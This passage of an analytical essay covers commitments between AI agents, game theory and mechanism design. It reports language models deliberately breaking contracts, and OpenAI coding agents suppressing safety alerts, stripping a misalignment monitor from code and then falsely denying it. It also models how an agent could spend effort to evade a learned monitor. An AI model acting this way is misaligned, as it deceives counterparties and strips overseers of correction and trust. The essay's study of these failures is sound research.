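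Shi and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 read the models' stated reasons in 20,428 cases of promise-breaking and score how aware each model seemed to be of what it was doing. For most models, the majority of the reasons showed little awareness, and many did not mention the announcement. The researchers conclude that the models were mostly pursuing payoff without reflection, not setting out to deceive. A monitor that looked for an intention to break a promise would have missed most of these cases. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so the models may have considered things they did not mention.

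The study's main weakness as evidence about committed agents is that the models did not make the promises themselves. The researchers assigned each announcement and told the model it had made that announcement publicly, so that every model faced the same choices. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too, but I doubt that follows. A model choosing its own announcement might choose one it was willing to keep, and it could see its reasons for the promise when deciding whether to keep it. The prompt also told the models to maximize their outcome, which a model could reasonably take as permission to ignore the announcement.

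### Suppliers who stop delivering

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) introduces a longer test called ContractSim. A customer and a caterer sign a contract for pizza, pasta and soup. Over 11 weeks, the customer pays in the odd weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients, cooks and delivers in the even ones. Ingredient prices can change from week to week, food can spoil, and part of the caterer's ingredient order may never arrive. Only the caterer sees these problems, but both sides see all payments and deliveries.

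The researchers tested negotiating a contract separately from carrying it out. To measure breaches, they wrote 180 contracts themselves and gave them to three models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model played either the customer or the supplier against a program. One version of the program kept the contract for as long as the model did, and stopped trading once it detected a breach.

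Against this cooperative partner, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games. In the supplier role, Claude Opus 5 did so in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. A program that tried to comply in the same role failed in only 2.8% of games, so bad luck explains few of the models' breaches.

GPT-5.6 Sol's breach rate as a customer reached 90%, typically because it withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived. It complied in about 83% of individual weeks, roughly the rate of a customer who makes five payments out of six. Its partner could punish it only by refusing to trade, and by the last week there was nothing left to trade. An agent whose effective sanction is zero breaks its promise at the slightest temptation, and GPT-5.6 Sol came close to doing that. It finished with an average of 366, versus 344 for a customer program that complied.

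One supplier run comes closer to A's situation. Claude Opus 5 delivered what it owed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. It then deliberately broke the contract, reasoning that it would lose less by giving up the payment than by delivering. In this, it acted like the version of A that re-plans for payoff. In the most volatile version of the game, the ingredients for a pizza cost between $4 and $8, so a profitable contract can become unprofitable within a couple of weeks.

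The researchers found no sign that the models breached because the contracts were too hard to keep. They varied the chance that a willing supplier could satisfy the contract from 55% to 95%, and the models breached about as often throughout. Clauses that allowed substitutes or late delivery didn't reduce breaches either. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done partly with another model, the researchers classified 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate but only 56% of the suppliers'. Some of the suppliers' apparent unwillingness was therefore probably poor planning, which easier terms did not fix.

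The original prompt told the models only to maximize their own utility. Breaches fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when the researchers added an instruction not to be the first to break the contract or told the models about incentives such as repeated dealings. The models also earned less. As suppliers, they earned much less than the program that complied, so they gave up more than compliance required.

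That result is encouraging for an owner who wants an honest agent. It is much less reassuring for B, because the same model can be reliable under one prompt but not another, and B can't see what A's owner has told A.

The agents in ContractSim could not renegotiate or send messages once they had a contract. A supplier whose costs had doubled could not ask to be released, so the breach rates may be higher than they would be between agents that can talk. The models did little to protect themselves beforehand. In a separate set of 162 negotiations, they reached agreement 159 times and included a clause for changed circumstances only when a prompt had suggested one.

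The partner also saw every missed payment and short delivery, and there was no classifier between the two sides. ContractSim therefore shows models breaking costly promises when the consequences are light, but not what they would do if they could avoid the consequences by hiding the breach.

### Promises an agent cannot keep

An agent can also fail to keep its word because it never had the means. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that says it will remind you tomorrow but runs only when you write to it. They call this an empty commitment, a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or setup can carry out.

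Whether a commitment is empty depends on how the agent is set up when it speaks, so the checker that Tang and colleagues built can detect an empty commitment immediately. A language model first picks out any promises in a reply, without knowing what tools the agent has. Fixed rules then compare each promise with the agent's abilities, and a language model handles the unclear cases and judges the reply as a whole. The checker also looks for replies that falsely report an action as done, and for promises the agent could have kept but did nothing to arrange, such as offering a reminder without calling the reminder tool. Its final labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators, and its errors were mostly false alarms.

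Researchers sent 293 requests, such as reminders and callbacks, to agents with different tools. When the agent had no tools and no description of its own limits, four small open models failed in 45.9% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable model, failed in 4.4%, though it also judged the replies. It did better mainly by declining or asking questions. All five models sometimes promised something they could do but didn't take the step needed to do it.

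Telling the small models what they could not do cut their failures by nearly half when no tool could serve the request. It made no difference when they had a scheduler and only needed to use it, so the two failures have different remedies. Neither looks like evasion, since an agent gains nothing by forgetting to set a reminder.

On the cluster, A might promise equal priority without having permission to move B's jobs up the queue. B would see the same late jobs as if A had chosen to break its promise, and a larger bond would not prevent the delay. A check at signing would catch the missing permission, but not a later loss of ability, for instance if half the machines failed. In that case, B could use the method from ContractSim and compare A's record with that of a program that complies whenever it can. If the program would have delivered B's jobs on time, inability does not explain the delay.

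### Agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its coding agents had weakened the system that monitors them for misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with what people intended. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes the incidents in detail.

On October 3, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employee feedback from the company's Slack into test tasks, and told it not to post any messages while searching. When a problem with the monitor held up the work, the agent considered whether that instruction also covered automatic safety alerts. It first decided that the instruction did not, and a second agent working for it agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The first agent then changed its mind and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept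 recording what it found, but nobody received a warning. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying a feature from existing code. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. The GPT-6 Astra agent passed the job to a helper with a looser version of that requirement, and both then read the looser wording as permission to leave the monitor out. The finished code had no monitor, and the agent did not mention this in its report. When the user asked, the agent denied having removed the monitor.

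Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI detected both incidents on the day they happened. It also reports that the agent denied having removed a monitor that was in operation. OpenAI treats this answer as false, and the agent had earlier recognized that the new code would lack monitoring. The agent may have been distinguishing between a running monitor and one missing from new code. If so, the user could not have been expected to guess that.

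Neither incident reached OpenAI's highest severity level, and no automatic system stopped either run. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI had already seen several cases of agents launching new software with its monitoring switched off, though the agents themselves were still monitored.

OpenAI has offered more than one possible explanation but has not chosen between them, saying, "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior." The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thinks the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes on with its task and treats a safeguard as another obstacle. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports a similar possibility, that the models were overzealous in following instructions, and an alternative, that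 they have a particular tendency to evade monitoring.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports OpenAI's finding that both agents had considered keeping the safeguards and then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. An agent that cares only about finishing would read the instructions that way, and so would one looking for an excuse. Their wording therefore doesn't settle the agents' motive. The false denial looks worse than the removal, but an agent might also give a false answer to present its work as complete.

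OpenAI plans to test the explanations by comparing pairs of matched situations, rerunning the agents from the same point, and examining the models' internal activity. A useful pair would give an agent the same awkward instruction about a misalignment monitor and about an equally inconvenient component unrelated to oversight, such as a usage counter. Evasion would be the better explanation if agents mostly drop the monitor, and overzealousness would be if they drop both equally often.

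These incidents matter for A's case because they show that current agents can interpret a monitoring requirement in a way that lets them avoid it during ordinary work, with no obvious reward for doing so. Neither agent was escaping a costly promise, since neither had made a commitment to a counterparty or stood to lose a bond. The incidents also show that a monitor gives little protection when the agent it watches can change it. B's effective sanction of 32 assumes that A has to work around the monitor. If A could edit the monitor's code as part of its normal duties, the sanction might be close to zero.

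These were single incidents that OpenAI chose to publish. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, or roughly 170 sessions. In some of the severe cases it describes, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, or reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it. These agents had not made commitments that later became costly either, so the 2% is best read as a background rate that a costly commitment might raise.

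### Looking for all three elements at once

A direct test of A's situation would need an agent that made the commitment itself, a later rise in the cost of keeping it, and a learned monitor that the agent could benefit from evading. The AI evidence includes each of these conditions, but never all three together.

| | Agent's own commitment | Later rise in cost | Learned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
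| Shi and colleagues | No, researchers assigned it | No, payoffs stayed fixed | No |
| Sajja and Zimmermann | No, researchers wrote the contracts | In part, prices varied by week | No |
| Tang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, but with no penalty |
| OpenAI's two incidents | No | No | A misalignment monitor, but no bond |

ContractSim comes closest to testing the effect of rising costs, but its prices move at random each week, and the researchers did not raise them at a chosen point to see whether breaches followed. The models also performed contracts that other people had written, although the same project had them negotiate their own. In *Empty Commitments*, a checker reads promises that the agents made themselves, but the agents would have lost nothing by keeping them.

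Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its grader but not what it would lose by keeping its promise to be honest. Wei and colleagues' agents gained nothing by dropping a promise.

None of these experiments combines all three elements. Someone may have run one that does, but the two closest projects both leave parts of the combination unfinished. Shi and colleagues propose letting models make their own announcements and testing penalties for inconsistency. Sajja and Zimmermann list renegotiation, arbitration and the design of institutions that keep agents honest for future work.

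For now, the closest match to the full sequence is the case of the European governments. They made the commitment themselves, a recession made it more expensive to keep, and many of them then moved their deficits to where their monitor, Eurostat, did not look. Their case lacks a learned classifier, since Eurostat applied written rules that governments could study in advance.

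## What makes a commitment binding rather than merely monitored?

A binding commitment does not depend on anyone noticing a breach. B's monitor reads what A has already done, so it can report a breach but cannot stop it. Similarly, Eurostat could report that a government had broken the deficit limit, but it could not stop the spending.

### The distinction in symbols

Game theorists describe the strongest kind of commitment as a restriction on the player's own choices. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a model by Renou in which each player names a subset of its possible actions and then has to choose from that subset. If A's choices shrink from {keep, break} to {keep}, the temptation c no longer matters, whether it is 10 or 70.

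A commitment can also bind A by leaving both choices open and attaching an automatic charge F to a breach. A then gains c − F by breaking the promise, and nothing it does to hide the breach changes F. With a monitor, A gains c − S, where the effective sanction is

S = the minimum over e of [e + r(e) × F],

and r(e) is the monitor's recall once A has spent e on hiding. In the example, S is only 32 when F is 100. An automatic charge of just over 70 would hold A to its promise at a cost of 70. With the monitor, that takes a bond of about 4,480.

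An agreement can have precise terms without binding anyone. Sajja and Zimmermann define a contract as the set of policies that satisfy its terms with at least a stated probability (95% in their experiments). This defines compliance, but an agent that has signed can still follow a policy outside the set, as their language models often did.

A commitment also influences the other side only if they know about it. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) measures a player's commitment power by how many groups of its strategies the opponent can tell apart. In randomly generated games, the player got most of the benefit of commitment once the opponent could distinguish two groups. B may therefore gain a good deal from being able to check one simple fact about A, such as whether a restriction is in place.

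### Trigger and consequence

An enforced commitment has two parts: a trigger, the event that sets off enforcement, and a consequence. Suppose a program holds A's bond and pays B the moment the monitor raises a flag. The payment is automatic, so A can't delay or contest it. But the trigger still depends on a classifier, so A can keep its money by evading the classifier. The commitment is therefore still only monitored, and its effective sanction is still 32.

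The opposite arrangement also has a weakness. If B's records show conclusively which jobs ran late, but an arbitrator decides whether A pays, A can hope for leniency. The commitment binds A only if A can't influence either the trigger or the consequence.

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, make a similar distinction for programs that run on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. Such a device can guarantee its integrity with cryptographic proofs that a computation ran as promised. Or it can be "optimistic", relying on someone to spot a violation and penalize it. Most devices in use in 2023 were optimistic, partly because proofs took a lot of computation. Proving that a model the size of GPT-2 had run correctly made it 10 to 20 times slower. Sun and colleagues warn that the optimistic approach falls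 short when payoffs are occasionally enormous, and cite a $20 million loss after someone exploited lopsided payoffs. Similarly, a bond sized for A's usual temptation to break the commitment is too small when that temptation jumps.

A proof would not fix B's monitor, because it could show that the classifier ran on the log and returned "compliant", but not that "compliant" was the right answer. Sun and colleagues point out that a commitment can be fully credible even when the information that goes into it is false.

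### From removed options to reputation

The devices below run roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Device | On the cluster | What would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Removed option | A has no permission to reorder B's jobs | The permissions, or the assumption that reordering is the only way to break the promise |
| Escrow with a self-executing contract | A program pays B for every late job, using a count that A can't change | The program, the count or the supply of money |
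| Hard-coded filter | A fixed rule rejects any schedule that gives B less than half the machine time | The rule, if some breach satisfies it |
| Blocking classifier | A learned model stops schedules that it labels as breaches | The model's judgment of one schedule |
| Alarm | The same model warns B | The model's judgment, or the response to the warning |
| Reputation | Other agents hear of a breach and avoid A | The news, the link to A's identity or A's need for future partners |

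The devices at the top suit only simple promises. Leskelä, whose survey of commitment methods includes most of them, sees an advantage in simple automatic mechanisms because outsiders can understand them without understanding the agent. A company that sinks money into a factory, for instance, has visibly tied itself to a strategy. But Leskelä doubts that such mechanisms could express most interesting contracts. A fixed rule can enforce "half the machine time", but not "treat B's jobs as you would your own". Leskelä also notes that a capable agent may still be able to arrange its surroundings so that it can defect.

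A self-executing contract also needs somebody to run it. On a blockchain, the operators who order transactions can see what others have committed to do, then insert their own transactions just before or after to profit. An operator with a stake in the outcome can therefore exploit a contract even when it executes exactly as written.

A hard-coded filter and a blocking classifier both bind A only against the breaches they detect. But A and B can both work out beforehand which schedules a hard-coded filter will allow, so B can ask for a better price to cover the breaches it misses. This is much harder with a classifier when nobody knows where it fails.

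Blocking is a poor deterrent. Suppose the monitor blocks the breaches it flags, but A has posted no bond. A blocked attempt leaves A keeping its promise, which is no worse than if it had never tried. Since an unhidden attempt succeeds 10% of the time, A gains on average by trying at any temptation above zero. At a temptation of 70, A spends about 18 on concealment under the earlier formula for hiding. It then gets past the monitor 86% of the time and gains 42 on average, compared with 38 when it faces the bond alone. If A also forfeits a bond of 100 when it is blocked, the effective sanction rises to about 36 at a temptation of 50 and 37 at 70, so A still evades in both cases.

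Blocking is still worth having because it prevents harm from honest mistakes. If A misreads the promise and doesn't try to hide what it is doing, a classifier with 90% recall usually stops the schedule before B loses its 60. An alarm reaches B only after the loss, and may not reach B at all if an agent can suppress it, as one did at OpenAI.

Damage to reputation has no fixed trigger and no fixed consequence. Sun and colleagues warn that software agents can escape a bad reputation by taking on new identities, which is easier for them than for people.

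### When a theorem assumes enforcement

Some results about trustworthy AI assume a binding commitment. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must state its confidence before acting. If its stated confidence is high enough, it may act without human approval. Its reward depends on the accuracy of that confidence and the value of the tasks it gets to carry out.

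Suppose the approval threshold is 0.9 and the agent's true chance of success is 0.75. Under a standard scoring rule, reporting 0.9 lowers its expected score by 0.15², or 0.0225. If approval is worth 0.04 on the same scale, the agent gains by exaggerating. The number of tasks needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting one half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

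Lovén and colleagues prove that an agent in this position can't combine choosing the most useful action, reporting accurately and always acting without approval if some tasks are beyond its reliable ability. One of their two remedies is for the agent to commit to reporting truthfully and handing the difficult tasks to a competent delegate. The theorem for this remedy assumes that any deviation is "blocked or voided by the verifier". They acknowledge that this is an assumption about institutions and doesn't follow from the agent's payoffs or the chance of detection. The theorem therefore shows what a binding commitment would achieve, but not how to get one.

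Their other remedy, which doesn't need enforcement, is to have a separate critic report the confidence. The critic's reward depends only on accuracy, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. But it needs as much information about the task as the agent has, and the share of unsafe tasks that get through grows in proportion to its error. B could likewise get its reports from a system that gains nothing when A saves 70, though that system would still have to recognize a breach.

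### Contracts that language models write for themselves

Binding one side is not always enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so if only one player binds itself to cooperate, the other still gains by cheating. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by making the commitment conditional. Each agent proposes an action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, the environment carries out the joint plan, and otherwise each agent acts freely. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. *CoopEval* (2026) also requires joint agreement. Each language model designs a contract, and the models then vote on which one to adopt.

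Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested what happens when the trigger changes. Two copies of a language model, one holding red chips and the other blue, cross a board of red and blue squares. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of that color. A player scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip it has left, or nothing if it falls short. Players can promise to give up chips for each other's squares, but without a contract they can break the promise and keep a chip worth 5 points.

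Without contracts, the six models failed to keep an average of 32% of these promises. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B, although some failures happened because a player had run out of chips.

In one version of the experiment, the players negotiated a contract that became a structured list of squares and payments. When a player moved onto a listed square, the program transferred the chip. In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model read the whole negotiation at each turn to decide whether the contract covered the move. If the judge decided that it did, the transfer was automatic, as in the first version.

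On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 79% of games with the programmed contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with the ordinary-language one. Wyse and colleagues found the judge highly accurate, so its errors are unlikely to explain the 46%. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, roughly 2.6 per game when the players needed four. The difference came from how the players handled the uncovered squares. With the ordinary-language contract, they proposed only 1.4 further deals per game, compared with 3.0 under the programmed one, and more often cited the contract as a reason not to trade. They seem to have relied too heavily on an agreement that didn't cover their whole route.

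These results favor precise terms, but they are weak evidence about evasion. The transfer went through as soon as the judge approved it, so the player who owed the chip had little chance to hide a breach. The models were also well behind the best available in 2026, and most played each board once.

A binding contract can also lock in a lopsided deal. In a third version, players could make binding contracts to share points at the end. On boards where only one player needed help, 39% of these contracts gave points to just one player.

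### Why hidden commitment power earns nothing

Suppose A is hard to tempt, perhaps because its owner has removed most of the ways to break the promise, but B can't see this. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) shows that under certain conditions A gains nothing from being hard to tempt.

Li's main example is a borrower who offers an interest rate r to an investor. The investor chooses an amount i to invest, at a cost of i + i²/2, and the borrower gains 2i from it. The borrower then either repays i + ri or defaults and loses an endowment worth θ. A larger θ makes default less attractive, so θ measures the borrower's commitment power. Only the borrower knows θ.

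If the investor is sure of repayment, its best investment i equals the offered rate r. The borrower then earns r − r², which is highest at a rate of 0.5, where it earns 0.25 and owes 0.75. The borrower can credibly offer that rate if it is known to have at least 0.75. If it is known to have only 0.1, it can credibly offer no more than about 0.092, and earns 0.083.

When θ is private, the weak borrower wants to copy the strong one's offer and then default. Suppose 80% of borrowers are strong and everyone offers 0.5. The investor expects some defaults, so it invests only 0.2. The strong borrower repays and earns 0.1, while the weak one defaults and earns 0.3.

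This arrangement breaks down if the investor considers who would gain from a different offer. A strong borrower could offer slightly under 0.2. An investor who trusted that offer would still invest almost 0.2, and the borrower would earn about 0.16 instead of 0.1. A weak borrower would gain nothing from the same offer, since it defaults anyway and would receive slightly less investment. The investor should therefore conclude that the offer comes from a strong borrower. Game theorists call this reasoning the Intuitive Criterion.

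The only outcome that survives it is for every borrower to offer 0.092 and earn 0.083. A strong borrower can't escape this outcome by offering more, because a weak borrower earning 0.083 would now make the same offer and default. In this example, the borrowers and the investor all end up worse off than when everyone offered 0.5.

The general theorem rests on four assumptions. First, the promiser wants the other party to do more, but the more the other party does, the more tempted the promiser is to renege. Reneging also weakens the other party's incentive. Second, types of promiser differ only in how attractive they find reneging. Third, honoring a stronger incentive lowers the promiser's payoff more. The fourth is technical and includes the condition that both parties are indifferent between honoring and reneging at the same point. Under these assumptions, every type earns exactly what the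 type with the least commitment power would earn if everyone knew its type. A version of the result holds when the penalty for reneging compensates nobody, provided the other party doesn't randomize.

The cluster is only an analogy, since A's problem includes detection and Li's does not, but it suggests how A's owner should spend money. If B knows that some agents like A have an effective sanction of 19 and others 70, but can't tell which is which, privately raising the 70 to 90 wouldn't persuade B to pool more machines. B would pool more if it knew the 19 had been raised, or if an inspection separated the two groups. Li reaches a similar conclusion about credit ratings, where each borrower gets the terms that suit the weakest member of its rating band.

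The result applies to a single deal. In earlier models of repeated relationships, private information about commitment does affect the contract, and Li suggests that the value of continuing the relationship may explain the difference. A and B deal every day, so B may gradually learn which kind of agent it has, though only from days when keeping the promise is costly.

### Moving the temptation somewhere else

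A's owner can install a filter that A can't remove, but the owner may be able to remove it. When keeping the promise costs 70, the owner probably pays it, so the owner is now tempted to break the promise, as A was.

Economists have debated the same question about central banks. One proposal for curbing the temptation to create surprise inflation was a contract between the government and its central bank. McCallum objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that such contracts don't overcome the motive for inconsistency but "merely relocate it." The government has to enforce the contract, and it is as tempted by surprise inflation as the bank is. The same paper also argues that a central bank with no way to bind itself need not give in to the temptation, just as a resolute A would not.

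Driffill and Rotondi, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, reply that relocation can help if undoing the delegation is costly. In their model, a government that wants a more obliging central banker incurs a cost when it dismisses the present one. Delegation then lets more economies sustain zero inflation than could without it.

I think the reply is right, but how well the filter protects B depends on what removing it would cost A's owner. Call that cost K. The owner leaves the filter alone as long as keeping the promise costs less than K. If K is 5, the filter protects B less well than the original monitor, whose effective sanction is 32. If removal requires a month's notice and the agreement of an outside company, K might be 80, which is enough to protect the promise when keeping it costs 70. B must also be able to tell whether the filter is still there, which is again monitoring, but checking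 one piece of software is usually easier than judging every schedule that A produces.

### Who monitors the monitor

B may rely on someone else to check the filter or label A's breaches, but that party has incentives too, and so would anyone added to watch them. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, asks whether a chain of checkers can work if nobody in it cares about the truth for its own sake.

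The paper's example is a drug test that uses two blood samples. One laboratory tests sample A, and then another tests sample B. No evidence remains to contradict the second laboratory, so it can report whatever suits it, or skip the test to save money. The first laboratory foresees this. Since the second report won't depend on the truth, it can't be used to reward an honest result or expose a false one, so the first laboratory has no reason to test honestly either.

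Having 1,000 samples doesn't help, because the incentives still unravel in the same way, from the last sample to the first. Strulovici proves that if each investigation uses up evidence and the supply has any upper limit, no investigator does any informative work, whatever rewards a planner designs, so the evidence never runs out.

The argument fails when people can examine the evidence repeatedly, as they can with a mathematical proof. Investigators can then earn a reward if later findings support their report and incur a penalty if they don't. Large enough rewards and penalties can reveal the truth to any desired accuracy. This helps B, because many checkers can read the same log of A's behavior without using it up. But rereading can't recover what the log never recorded, and B has to protect the log from anyone who would gain by altering it.

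There are other ways out of the regress:

- Investigators may believe that a later one is probably honest. That belief can be enough to keep the earlier ones honest, and Strulovici warns that losing it does real damage.
- Leonid Hurwicz suggested that three agents could monitor one another in a circle, so that the chain never ends. Strulovici objects that this ignores bribes between them.
- David Rahman proposed secretly ordering some violations to see whether the monitor reports them. Whoever ordered a violation already knows the truth and needs no further checker. This requires violations that are cheap to fake, and no collusion between the organizer and the agents being monitored.

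The people who label a learned classifier's training data might skip work to save money, even though the classifier itself doesn't. To check for this, B could use Rahman's method and plant staged breaches in the records it sends for labeling.

Leskelä considers a more ambitious solution, a shared arbitrator far more capable than the agents whose intentions it verifies. If several agents of similar ability built it together, no single agent could easily bias it. But running the arbitrator could cost more than the deals it made possible were worth, and even a much more capable system might fail to understand a large neural network.

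### What binding costs

A perfectly binding promise also holds when both sides would be better off without it. If keeping the promise costs A 70 and a breach costs B only 60, forcing A to keep it costs the pair 10 more than a breach would. Evasion costs the pair 82, so a binding promise is still better than a monitor that A will evade, as long as keeping the promise costs less than 82.

Whether A and B should want a binding promise when they sign depends on how costly keeping it might become. Suppose the cost is 10 with a probability of 80% and 70 otherwise. Their average loss is 22 if the promise binds A, and 24.4 if A evades when the cost is high. If the high cost is 150 instead of 70, their average loss rises to 38 with the binding promise but stays at 24.4 with the monitored one.

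A and B can avoid most of this waste by giving B the power to switch off the restriction. A still can't break the promise on its own, but when the cost of keeping it reaches 70, A can buy its release from B. A will have to pay at least 60, because it can no longer threaten to evade.

Threats are more dangerous to automate than promises, since everyone hopes that a threat will never be carried out. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) studies irrevocable commitments that can depend on what others commit to do. In its example about nuclear weapons, a country that commits first can extract favors from the rest. But if the others refuse, or the commitment device misreads events, the threat is carried out. Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused nuclear deterrence systems to launch by mistake.

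On the cluster, B might program its machines to leave the shared pool permanently whenever the monitor flags a breach. If the monitor checks A once a day and has a 1% false-alarm rate, there is a 63% chance that a false alarm would trigger the withdrawal within 100 days, even if A always kept its promise. Letting B review the flag and cancel the withdrawal would reduce that risk, but A could then hope to persuade B to excuse a real breach. A one-day suspension could remain fully automatic, because an honest A would lose only about one day in a hundred to false alarms.
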